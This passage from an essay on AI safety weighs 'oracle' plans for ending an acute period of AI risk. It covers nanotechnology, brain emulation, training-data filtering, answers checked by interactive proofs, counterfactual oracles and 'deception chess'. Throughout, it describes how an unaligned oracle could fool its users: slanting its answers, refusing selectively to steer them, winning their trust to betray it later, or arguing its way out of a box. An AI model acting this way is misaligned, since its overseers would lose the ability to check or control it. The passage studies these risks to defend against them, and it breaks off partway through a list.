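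Even governments that agree to cooperate have to decide what to do with the evidence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan explains in detail how to make all use of computing power visible but contains no decision procedures. Suppose inspectors find an unfamiliar program running on 3,000 chips, and the owner says that it predicts the weather. Somebody has to decide whether to believe the owner, how long the investigation may take and whether the machines must stop in the meantime. An oracle could advise on these decisions, but both governments would have to accept its advice, including the one whose chips it advised switching off.

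## Plans that ask about technologies other than AI

An oracle's users could avoid both AI design and inspections by asking how to build some other technology that would end the acute risk period. The usual suggestions are molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule), whole-brain emulation and the enhancement of human intelligence. If one of these works, then premise 3, that anything powerful enough to end the period is an AI or can't run without one, may be false. But these plans may only postpone the AI-design question, leaving somebody else to work out how to build a safe AI years later, without the oracle's help.

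### Molecular nanotechnology

The users would ask for the design of a tiny factory that assembles molecules precisely, and for a way to build the first one with ordinary laboratory equipment. They could then use it to make machines that spread around the world and disable AI chips, as in Yudkowsky's deliberately extreme example. Because manufacturers could make more chips, the machines would have to persist for decades and keep recognising them.

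How much AI this needs depends on how hard people try to evade the machines. Machines that followed a fixed rule, such as "destroy any silicon with this pattern of wires", would need very little software. In an online discussion of the idea, one participant expected people to find ways around whatever definition of a graphics processor the machines used. An engineer might switch to another material, or disguise the chips as part of a solar panel. To detect these chips, the machines would have to work out what an unfamiliar object is for. A machine that can do that is an AI, so Premise 3 holds for this version of the plan.

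Yudkowsky makes a similar point through Bob in the dialogue about the provability oracle. Bob tells Alice that if she asks how to build an "intelligent, directed nanotechnological system", then "you might as not well bother pretending it's an Oracle". The wording is garbled, but he evidently means that she might as well have built a genie. His point doesn't apply to a benchtop factory that makes brain scanners under human supervision, because such a factory need not be intelligent.

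However, the bench factory could also make computer chips. If it made computing a thousand times cheaper, and algorithms improve threefold each year, the gain would equal about 6.3 years of algorithmic progress. A rival who stole the design would learn nothing about AI from it but could train a much more powerful AI. The answer is therefore capability-relevant by the definition used here, even though it is entirely about chemistry.

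People also disagree about how long the plan would take. Yudkowsky thinks we can be fairly sure that such machines are possible, because living cells are already molecular machines and engineers can design stronger ones on paper. He compares the two to birds and aeroplanes. His argument is about what physics allows, but an oracle's users need instructions that work. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that even a superintelligence could not build them in a single attempt. A critic in another discussion gives a plausible reason. Laboratories have studied matter at this scale with different equipment, and their results fit many theories of how it behaves. A superintelligence could list those theories, but it would need new experiments to find out which is true.

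If the critic is right, the oracle's first answer would be a list of experiments. Thirty rounds of two months each would take five years, and people would have to do much of the work by hand or build robots to do it. Five years is too long if rivals are only about two years behind, as Yudkowsky guesses.

### Whole-brain emulation

To emulate a brain, the users would ask how to record it in enough detail, which details matter, and how to run the recording on a computer. They would probably test the method on simpler tissue and then on increasingly complex animals before trying it on a person.

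Yudkowsky's fifty uploaded researchers would use their extra time to solve alignment. Another proposal is to run thousands of very fast copies of the best available thinkers, who would watch AI projects everywhere and intervene locally before any became dangerous. This might end the period of AI danger without anyone building a safe AI. It would also give whoever controlled the emulations extraordinary power over everyone else.

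Simulating researchers at higher speed takes proportionally more computing power. If simulating one brain at normal speed takes 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second (only a guess, since estimates differ enormously), fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed would need 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. If each AI chip performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, that is ten million chips, a hundred times as many as in a 100,000-chip machine. At normal speed the researchers would need only a thousand chips, but they would have no more time than their rivals.

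This is one reason people often object to the plan by saying that anyone with enough hardware to run emulations could already run an AI more capable than people. One reply is to ask the oracle for much faster computers as well. But faster computers help everybody who builds AI, so this has the same problem as the bench factory.

The neuroscience needed for brain emulation could also produce knowledge about AI design. Although people can in principle copy a brain without understanding it, somebody has to decide which features of a neuron to record, and in doing so learns something about which features matter for thinking. A rival could use that knowledge to build a brain-like AI, which wouldn't need to resemble any particular person. Moving from emulation to brain-like AI is an easy step. In one discussion of emulation, a participant who thought the full plan too hard suggested training software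 to reproduce the activity of parts of the brain, or building an AI with an architecture similar to the brain's and roughly similar rewards.

Emulation may not refute premise 3, because an emulated researcher is an AI on a broad definition. It is a program with human-level abilities that its owner can copy and speed up. The important difference from other AIs is that its aims come from a person whom others have known for years. But those aims might not last. In the scenario described earlier, uploaded people who enhance themselves find that their values have changed.

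### Enhancement of human intelligence

One supporter of using AI to reach emulation later gave up on the plan after deciding that alignment was too hard for humanity to attempt this way. The supporter now prefers to stop AI development and work on human enhancement until a future generation is better able to solve alignment.

The oracle's users would ask which genetic variants affect intelligence and how to use them safely, or perhaps ask for a treatment that works on adults. These methods have little to do with AI, except for implants that connect brains to computers. Someone who stole the answer would get a method in genetics or medicine.

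The simplest method is to choose among a couple's embryos. Suppose the genetic differences among them affect IQ with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so if the parents could identify it perfectly, their child's expected IQ would rise by about 11.5 points. With a predictor whose correlation with the true genetic value was only 0.3, it would rise by about 3.5. Going far beyond the present human maximum would take repeated selection or direct editing of many genes. An oracle might know how to do this, but it couldn't deduce each gene's effect from first principles, so somebody would have to supply data from a great many people.

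Current work is modest. One project received $20,000 from the grants programme of Scott Alexander's blog to build a public tool that predicts educational attainment and intelligence from a person's genes. According to the announcement, even if everything went perfectly, the number would be only very weakly related to the user's actual IQ.

The delay is a greater problem than the science. An embryo chosen today would need about 25 years to become a young researcher. If the computing needed for a given AI fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 850 billion in that time. The trend will almost certainly not last that long, but no fixed limit on computing power is likely to stay effective through 25 years of progress. Enhancing adults would be faster, but nobody knows how to do it on the scale required.

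So enhancement is the clearest counterexample to premise 3, but also the plan least able to end the acute risk period alone. It makes more sense as a way to use the time that an international halt provides. Even then, if any clinic could offer the treatment, some of the people it made smarter would work on more powerful AI.

### Who asks the AI-design question, and when

Most of these plans eventually involve work on AI alignment. The fifty researchers have to solve it, and many supporters of enhancement hope that their smarter descendants will. The exceptions are plans that hold AI back permanently, using chip-destroying machines or emulations that watch everyone else. These plans need either an AI in the machines or a group of people whom the rest of the world can never remove.

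Putting off the question of AI design can still be valuable, because people then answer it instead of the oracle. If the users ask the oracle for an aligned successor, its unknown aims, if it has any, can influence every line of the answer. If they instead ask for a brain scanner, people with familiar motives work out the AI design and can explain each step to one another. The oracle could still have tampered with the scans, but the tampering would have to go undetected in animal tests and in interviews of the emulated people by those who knew the originals.

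Putting off the question of AI design can also reduce the risk of disclosure. Fifty emulations on one guarded computer don't have to publish anything or leave the site, and they can do decades of work before anyone outside learns what they have found. They can also decide not to build an AI, which is harder for a company that already has a design and fears its competitors.

None of this helps if a competitor builds a dangerous AI first. Suppose a group could build a successor from the oracle's design in one year, or emulations in five, while its nearest rival is three years from building a dangerous AI. Asking about emulation is safer, but the emulations would arrive two years too late, so the group would need some way to stop the rival in the meantime. Plans that have less to do with AI therefore tend to depend more on monitoring.

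### An oracle that knows nothing about AI

If the users never intend to ask about AI, they may not want the oracle to know about it. Yudkowsky has proposed a similar restriction for a system that designs nanotechnology. The system would start with no knowledge of AI design, its programmers or minds in general, and an alarm would sound if it began to reason about any of them. He expects this approach to fail, but thinks it would be much safer than having several AIs watch one another for deception, because those AIs would have to think about minds and deception all the time.

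He adds that the alarm should end the whole line of research. If the builders only interrupt the forbidden thought and let the system continue, another will eventually escape detection. An alarm that catches nine in ten forbidden thoughts has a 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent, chance of catching all of the first 20.

Keeping an oracle ignorant of AI design and human psychology would reduce both risks, because the oracle couldn't put AI-design knowledge in its answers and would find it harder to manipulate people. An oracle that answers chemistry questions might manage without psychology, but one used for brain emulation has to know a good deal about how brains produce thought. One critic doubts that the approach would work even for nanotechnology, since the devices a pivotal act needs may be impossible to design without thinking about minds. For example, someone designing machines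 to find hidden chips has to anticipate what the people hiding them will do.

### What filtering has achieved

A model's ignorance has to come from training, because telling a present-day model to be ignorant doesn't work. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a model told to behave as if it lived in an earlier period still draws on later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

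O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. They compiled a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 specialist documents. The strictest filter removed every training document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a second program readmitted harmless documents in the last phase of training. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the total computation.

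Always picking the longest answer on the original multiple-choice questions would score 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tested the models without showing them the choices together. On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

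The effect of the filtering was also fairly durable. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had been trained on the material and then trained to suppress it. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much training in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They suggest that the main obstacle for an attacker may be getting good data, because the dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. Someone who stole an oracle trained without material on AI would not have this difficulty, since researchers have published an enormous amount about AI.

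A thief might not need to train the oracle to get help with AI design. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. An oracle trained without text about neural networks could similarly start to help if given a textbook on them. The experiment was also limited because the models were small and uncompetitive, and the biology was only a proxy for truly dangerous knowledge.

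O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people or to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text had less success. If they are right, filtering could remove an oracle's knowledge of how to train an AI but might not remove a tendency to manipulate its users.

In a later experiment, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because an otherwise harmless article may contain a dangerous sentence. They cite an early language model that learned some French from fragments quoted in English documents.

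The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about a thirtieth. The filtered model scored roughly at chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for its use on an oracle, but even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

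AI would be harder to filter out than medicine. The filter would have to remove computer science and much of statistics and science fiction. If the oracle must also be ignorant of minds, the filter would have to remove almost every novel, letter and newspaper too, because they describe what people want and believe.

Even a much simpler boundary is difficult to enforce. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931. They used a program to remove anachronisms, but the model still learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books.

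Builders may also fail to notice a leak. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests historical models with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models generally show no knowledge of events after their cut-off dates, but the paper warns that this can't rule out leakage, because a model may have been trained on text about a later event and be unable to recall it. Similarly, if an oracle never mentioned AI, its builders couldn't be sure that its training data contained nothing about AI.

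### Whether the oracle could work it out anyway

Even if the filter works perfectly, an oracle that can invent molecular machines is an exceptionally good scientist and might rediscover what its builders withheld. It also has mathematics and physics to work from, and it may need to write programs for its own designs.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives this objection some support by showing that language models can combine clues scattered through their training data. In one experiment, a model was trained on information about an unnamed city and could then identify it as Paris and answer further questions about it. Other models were trained only on the results of individual coin tosses and could identify whether the coin was biased. These are small inferences, and the first model had presumably already been trained on text about Paris. Rediscovering a field of engineering that appears nowhere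 in the training data would be much harder.

The historical models offer a more direct test, because nobody in 1930 had written a program for a digital computer. Levine and colleagues showed such models a few Python programs and asked them to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly but steadily with model size.

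Some researchers think language models lack the necessary ability. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that these models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but have no mechanism for inventing a new explanation when there is little data. His main example of such an explanation is Einstein's general relativity.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment that fits this view. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival explanations from five episodes, three historical and two invented, and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87 per cent of the time when it could see the original names, and 48 per cent, no better than chance, when the researchers had replaced them. With the names replaced, it still answered correctly only on relativity, because it could recognise the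 formula. It was apparently remembering the history of science rather than judging the explanations. The experiment had only 60 trials in each condition, and leading models are far more capable than this one.

If Zahavy is right, the oracle probably couldn't rediscover AI, because it couldn't invent new explanations, but it might also fail to invent the nanotechnology its users want. The plan needs an oracle that can go far beyond what people know in chemistry without rediscovering what they already know about AI. This is possible, because cleverness in one field doesn't instantly produce results in another, and rediscovery takes time and computing power. The users could limit both by asking few questions and allowing the oracle only a short time for each, although that would also limit the difficulty of the machines it could design.

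## Whether an answer can be checked before it is used

An oracle that knows a great deal about AI might still be safe to use if people could check its answers before acting on them. Checking is easiest when a machine can do it. A pocket calculator can confirm that 7 × 13 = 91, regardless of who suggested the 7 or why. One proposal applies this kind of checking to an untrusted oracle. It also limits users to questions with a single correct answer, so that the oracle can't choose among several correct ones.

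### Questions with only one answer

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, proposes putting the AI in a box with a simple checking program. The users write a question in mathematical language, the AI gives the checker an answer and the evidence for it, and only the checker's verdict leaves the box. Alice's provability box does this for single theorems, but this proposal is meant to get whole designs out.

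The method suits questions in the class that computer scientists call NP. These are yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Does 91 have a factor from 2 to 9?" is one of them, and the number 7 is a certificate. To find the smallest factor of 91 (apart from 1), the users could ask four questions:

- Is there a factor from 2 to 9? Yes.
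- Is there one from 2 to 5? No.
- Is there one from 6 to 7? Yes.
- Is 6 a factor? No.

That leaves 7. The users only need to search up to 9, because the smallest factor of a number that isn't prime is never larger than its square root, here about 9.5. Each question roughly halves the range, so a 300-digit number would take only about 500 questions.

If the users had asked for any factor, the oracle could have chosen between 7 and 13. That choice is harmless, but a machine might have 1,024 acceptable designs, and by choosing among them the oracle could put 10 bits of information of its own choosing into the answer. The author therefore suggests asking for the shortest acceptable design and, if several are equally short, the first in alphabetical order. The users find the length by repeatedly halving the range, as with 91, and then ask about the design one symbol at a time.

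### Why a "no" needs its own proof

If the oracle says that 91 has a factor in a given range and offers 7, the checker can confirm the answer by dividing. A "no" is harder to check because, when the oracle offers no factor, there may be none in that range, or the oracle may have failed to find one or be withholding it.

Factoring 105 shows why this matters. Its smallest factor is 3, and the users would search from 2 to 10. Suppose the oracle says nothing about the range from 2 to 5, although 3 and 5 are both factors, and then proves that there is a factor from 6 to 10. Users who treat silence as a "no" will end up with 7, so the oracle will have chosen their answer without telling them anything false. The same trick would work against the commenter's plan to extract a design from Alice's box bit by bit.

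The users could rule out 2 to 5 by trying each number, but then they would hardly need an oracle. Factoring is also a convenient case because a complete list of prime factors is short and proves every "no" at once. Nobody knows of a similarly short way to prove that no design shorter than 10,000 characters meets a given specification.

An interactive proof can supply the missing evidence. The checker questions the oracle repeatedly and makes random choices that the oracle can't see. In a standard example, the oracle claims that two network diagrams differ by more than the labels on their points. The checker secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks which diagram it started from. If the claim is true, a sufficiently capable oracle can always answer correctly. Otherwise it can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 30 times in a row is about one in a billion.

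A more general method turns "no such design exists" into a claim about a very long sum, which the checker tests at random values. Mathematicians have proved that interactive proofs can settle every question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory (a class called PSPACE), even if the computer would need an astronomical amount of time. A tiny chance of error always remains, but more rounds reduce it. The author doesn't know how much extra work the oracle would need to produce such proofs, and it may be too much even for a very advanced AI.

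### What the users could ask for

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* rates four groups of uses:

| Use | Is it possible? | Is it pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, finding software flaws, breaking codes | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |
| Designing more capable AI | Probably | No |
| Designing AI that people can understand | Unclear | Maybe |

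None of these is both clearly possible and clearly pivotal. Nanotechnology would be the best counterexample to the argument that useful answers have to be about AI, but somebody would first have to describe mathematically both the device and how to make it. The author doesn't claim to know how hard that is. A proof would also show that the device works only if the physics in the question is accurate, and people may need experiments to get that right.

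To produce AI that people can understand, the oracle would search among programs made of simple, separate parts and return the one with the best score on a training task. It couldn't substitute a malicious program, because only one program would qualify. But a program can score well in training and still behave badly elsewhere, so somebody would have to read the returned program and work out what it does.

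Requiring a proof also doesn't ensure that the oracle will answer. An oracle whose goal is to get its users to build a certain kind of machine could answer the questions that help them build it and pretend the others are too hard. With 20 questions, it could choose among about a million patterns of answers and refusals. The author considers this a potentially fatal obstacle and suggests two partial remedies. The users could run several AIs on problems of different difficulty and stop using any that seem to be withholding answers. They could also decide in advance what to ask after each possible response.

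The strictest rule would be to fix the 20 questions in advance and abandon the project at the first refusal. The oracle could then only choose when to stop, which leaves 21 possible outcomes. But an honest oracle that couldn't answer the third question would also end the project. The author also admits that people may be unable to draw up a complete plan of questions unless they already know roughly how to carry out the pivotal act.

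### What a proof can't provide

The author's main obstacle is that nobody has a mathematical definition of the questions people most want to ask. An engineer can specify that a bridge must carry a certain load in a simulation, but nobody has defined "aligned" in a form that a program could check. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021) likewise starts from the lack of methods to prove that such an AI is safe. Users could instead ask for a proof of something they can define, such as "this program never sends data over a network", but it would prove only that. Asking the oracle to define "aligned" wouldn't help, because the checker would have nothing to compare the definition with.

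Requiring a unique, proven answer also doesn't reduce the risk from disclosure. The users might ask for the shortest program that trains a model to a given score on a given test with a given amount of computing. With a rule for breaking ties, this question has only one correct answer, so the oracle can't slant the answer. But anyone who stole the program would benefit from it as much as the users.

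These two problems make each other worse. An AI's performance on a test is easier to define than its alignment, so within AI design, the method works best on questions about making AI more capable, where a leak would do the most harm.

### Oracles with no reason to manipulate

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) try to remove the oracle's reason for manipulating its readers, and don't require a formal proof of each answer. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape more than anything else, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually persuade people to release it.

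Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Usually the users switch it off without a reward as soon as it has answered, and only then read the answer. Occasionally a random event hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then compares the answer with what later happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle has no information about which case it is in, but manipulating readers would gain it nothing, because it gets no reward when anyone reads its answer.

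The users can choose a reward that is highest on average when the oracle answers honestly. If *F* is the quantity they want to predict and *o* is the oracle's answer, they can set the reward at −(*F* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>. Suppose a share price will be either 10 or 20, with equal probability. An answer of 15 loses 25 points either way, while an answer of 10 loses either 0 or 100 points, an average of 50. The oracle's best answer is always the average value of *F* in the cases where nobody reads the prediction.

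Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a prediction, it partly fulfilled itself. The company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicted 6, the company made 7.8. As the design intends, the network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the predictions, but not when people did. An oracle designed to be accurate when people read its answer would instead predict 10.5 for the same company, and that prediction would raise the profit to 10.5.

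The design can answer some questions about AI, such as "What score will this model reach after training on this data?" If the answer goes unread, the laboratory can still train the model and let a program record the score. The design is not suitable for "Will this successor still obey us when it is more capable than we are?", because somebody would have to build the successor without having seen the answer, and if it disobeyed there might be nobody left to run the scoring system. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if people would test it when the answer goes unread. They also warn users not to ask a second oracle after an unread answer, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's reply.

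Their other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", can only choose from a short list of answers that its users already consider safe. In one example, the list contains research projects, including some in machine learning, and the oracle picks the one most likely to succeed. The users fund that project and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one. They can judge this as subjectively as they like.

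Having the oracle choose from a list is one of the least revealing ways to ask about AI design. If the list contains 16 alignment projects, the choice conveys only four bits. A thief can't learn much from it, though it might draw attention to a neglected idea. But people have to think of all 16 projects themselves, and the oracle can't tell them if the right one is missing.

Users can't safely get around this by combining many short answers. If they think messages of up to 5 bits are safe, they might ask two oracles for half of a 10-bit answer each. Each half could be harmless, but together they could form a message that gets both oracles released. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can divide into parts, so they can check each part before asking for the next. For the same reason, each oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer.

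Both designs rely on the oracle wanting the reward that its builders defined. *AGI Ruin* argues that training an AI on a precise target doesn't make it pursue that target in new situations. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented contraception. An oracle that acquired some other goal might care what people did after reading its answer, whether or not it got a reward.

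### Whether people can check what they couldn't produce

People would have to judge most answers about alignment themselves. *AGI Ruin* says that answers people can check won't save the world, since there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". People would turn to an AI only for a plan they couldn't have made themselves, so they wouldn't know enough to work out everything the plan will do. Yudkowsky imagines showing an air conditioner's design to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they haven't discovered.

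This is a good argument that people can't predict every consequence of an answer by reading it, but checking doesn't always require that. A medieval craftsman who built the air conditioner would feel the cold air at once, though he might not find out that the fluid in the pipes was poisonous until it leaked. So testing helps when failures appear quickly and harm few people, but not with a plan that people can try only once.

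Christiano is more hopeful about checking, and has said that "verification is easier than generation". In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to *AGI Ruin*, he still accepts that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, and that this explains most of the difference between Christiano's views on AI and his own.

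In comments that appear to be Christiano's, he draws his examples from research. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to invent one. A theory in physics is easier to check than to produce. Software is also easier to check than to write, if the reviewer can try it out and the programmer supplies clear explanations and good tests. In machine learning, he adds, a paper alone is often not enough, and a reviewer may need to see the code or have someone repeat the experiment.

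One reply, apparently from Wentworth, is that checking is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science because those fields have precise concepts. Alignment research doesn't have them yet, and finding them is a large part of the work. Christiano's examples also mostly involve authors who aren't trying to fool anybody. A participant in another discussion observed that writing a program can be easier than checking a stranger's, because the writer can keep to methods he understands.

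Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) argues against relying on an AI for this work. It starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't convince her that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks this usually happens when people hire someone to do thinking they couldn't do themselves.

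A commenter, Jonathan Paulson, objected that this would rule out most office work, since Tim Cook couldn't design an iPhone but Apple sells them. Wentworth replied that when outsourcing succeeds, it is usually because the client could have done each part of the work, is buying a standard product, or only wants to keep up appearances. He thinks patients rely on other doctors to notice bad treatment, because placebos easily fool patients. He also guessed, though it would be hard to test, that Steve Jobs could have done nearly every part of the iPhone's design himself, and offered this as a reason why Apple has produced nothing comparable since.

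Another commenter pointed out that many things are hard to make but easy to judge. Anyone could see that the Apollo astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. But Louis XV couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine at any price, because his doctors had no standard way to test whether a medicine worked. Wentworth mostly accepted this, and both agreed that alignment currently lacks such a test. Wentworth advises people to learn more about alignment themselves so they can better check other people's work, or an AI's.

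Wentworth's own example of failure is a slow, buggy app that his uncle commissioned for his septic-tank business. A reader commented that people can notice an app is slow without knowing how to program. Wentworth agreed and said his uncle had noticed, but couldn't have told a good programmer from a bad one beforehand.

An oracle's users might be worse off than the uncle, because a bad app annoys its owner from the first day, while a badly aligned successor might behave perfectly until it no longer needs to. Answers about alignment also vary in how easy they are to test. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* expresses the most optimism about research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and the hope that such research will then help with the more conceptual kind. For example, a method for detecting lies in a small model is easy to test on models that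 researchers have deliberately trained to lie, but there is no similar test for a theory of what a superintelligence ought to want.

### Advice from untrustworthy chess players

Chess offers an easy way to study advice that people can't fully check, because computers already play far better than any human. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, propose giving a player an oracle whose goal is either for the player to win or for the player to lose. The player knows the probability of each but not which oracle it has. The second kind is likely enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than always following it, and the player has to find a strategy better than either.

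At first the player would also be an AI, so that it could practise over millions of games. The main result would be the lowest probability of the oracle being friendly at which the player takes any of its advice. A threshold of 40 per cent would be worse news than one of 20 per cent. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, then either keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggested, which would show whether the advice had any effect.

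Desperate players are a special case because they may benefit from following an oracle that is probably unfriendly. If a prize is behind one of ten doors and the player knows nothing else, the oracle's suggestion is worth following whenever the chance that the oracle is friendly exceeds 10 per cent. Miller and colleagues expect that a chess player in a nearly hopeless position would also take advice from an adviser that is probably lying. People who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity face a similar choice when they consider a plan from an oracle.

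The paper also uses doors to study whether good advice earns trust. In one game, the player opens two doors in turn, and an oracle suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize and another a small one. A friendly oracle points to the great prize first. A hostile oracle would never do that, because nothing it could do later would cancel the player's gain. So a player who finds the great prize can trust the second suggestion. In another version, one door hides a trap that works only if the player opens that door second, and the trap does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle would now give away the prize to win the player's trust, so the player can't trust any oracle, even one that has pointed to the prize. An oracle that has supplied a real cure for tuberculosis may likewise have done so to get people to build the successor it designs.

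Miller and colleagues admit that chess can't prepare anyone for an oracle able to override a person's judgement completely. They also worry that a developer who outwits a chess oracle will feel ready for a superintelligence. Hostile oracles could also produce dangerous answers, such as a bridge design with a fatal flaw that no engineer would notice.

A volunteer called Zane later organised games with human advisers, one honest and two lying, and described the first in *Deception Chess*. The player, Alex, was rated roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers were rated up to about 1,500 to 1,600. Zane estimated the computer opponent's rating at 1,200 to 1,300. A player rated 400 points below an opponent normally scores about 9 per cent of the points, so Alex would probably have lost without help. Alex won in about two and a half hours, but afterwards thought one of the liars was 70 per cent likely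 to be the honest adviser.

That liar had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then ruin the game, but the computer played so badly that he never got the chance. He once tried to talk Alex out of the move he thought best by inventing a danger to the queen. Later analysis showed that the danger was real, so his lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake. Zane, the honest adviser, had supported that move. Near the end, Zane also recommended a sound sacrifice, which everyone else found too suspicious to accept.

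Alex focused on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and found this much easier than thinking of good moves. This mildly supports Christiano's view, although the advisers were only somewhat better than the player.

In the second game the gap was wider. A beginner advised by three people rated about 1,900 lost to a computer whose official rating of 1,400 was probably inflated. The decisive mistake came on move 22, when a liar suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was short and the beginner took the rook immediately. Afterwards he was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was a liar, and on learning that there was a second liar, he correctly identified that one too, with 90 per cent confidence. The player in the first game had won despite being wrong about his advisers.

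Zane organised only these two games, so they prove very little. But a plausible reason for the loss is that the advisers could hardly discuss positions more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles, which a liar can use as easily as an honest person.

The beginner also misunderstood the notation for chess moves, and some participants thought this spoiled the test. Another replied that the games were partly meant to measure such confusion. People today may understand very little about the skills needed to align a superintelligence, and an honest adviser would have to notice this and explain the basics in the time available.

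## What AI systems that do research show about separating safety from capability

An adviser who taught beginners enough to align a superintelligence might also teach them how to build one. Premise 4 of the main argument is that any instructions good enough to end the acute risk period also teach their readers how to build a dangerous AI. AI systems now do some alignment research, so people can check whether the results would help anyone build a more powerful AI.

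This evidence is indirect because today's research systems are agents, or genies in the terms used here, rather than oracles. They write code, train models, look at the scores and try again. They are also far too weak to end the acute risk period, and findings about their work may not apply to an oracle that could. But their work is still relevant because they produce written methods, which are much like an oracle's answers.

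### Safety tests and capability in 2024

Ren and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how closely safety and capability are correlated. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, using the weights that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the test scores. For each safety test, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that test and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the rankings are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −100 per cent that one is the reverse of the other.

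| Safety test | What a safer model does | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

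The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the first three safety tests largely measured capability again. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, because intuition is a poor guide. The choice of formula can also matter, since two common ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with accuracy of 95.5 and 20.1 per cent.

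These figures compare models, whereas premise 4 is about what people learn from an answer. The high correlation for ETHICS means that more capable models did better on moral questions, not that someone who learns how to improve a model's ethics also learns how to make it more capable. The negative correlations are more useful here. If more capable models were more likely to agree with whatever the user said, then making models more capable was not curing sycophancy, and a cure would require something other than added capability.

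### Agents that repair alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied particular cures. They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, and gave them ten failures to repair:

- sycophancy;
- helping with a harmful request that someone has disguised;
- obeying instructions hidden in a document;
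- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- revealing private information;
- exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored;
- hiding uncertainty.

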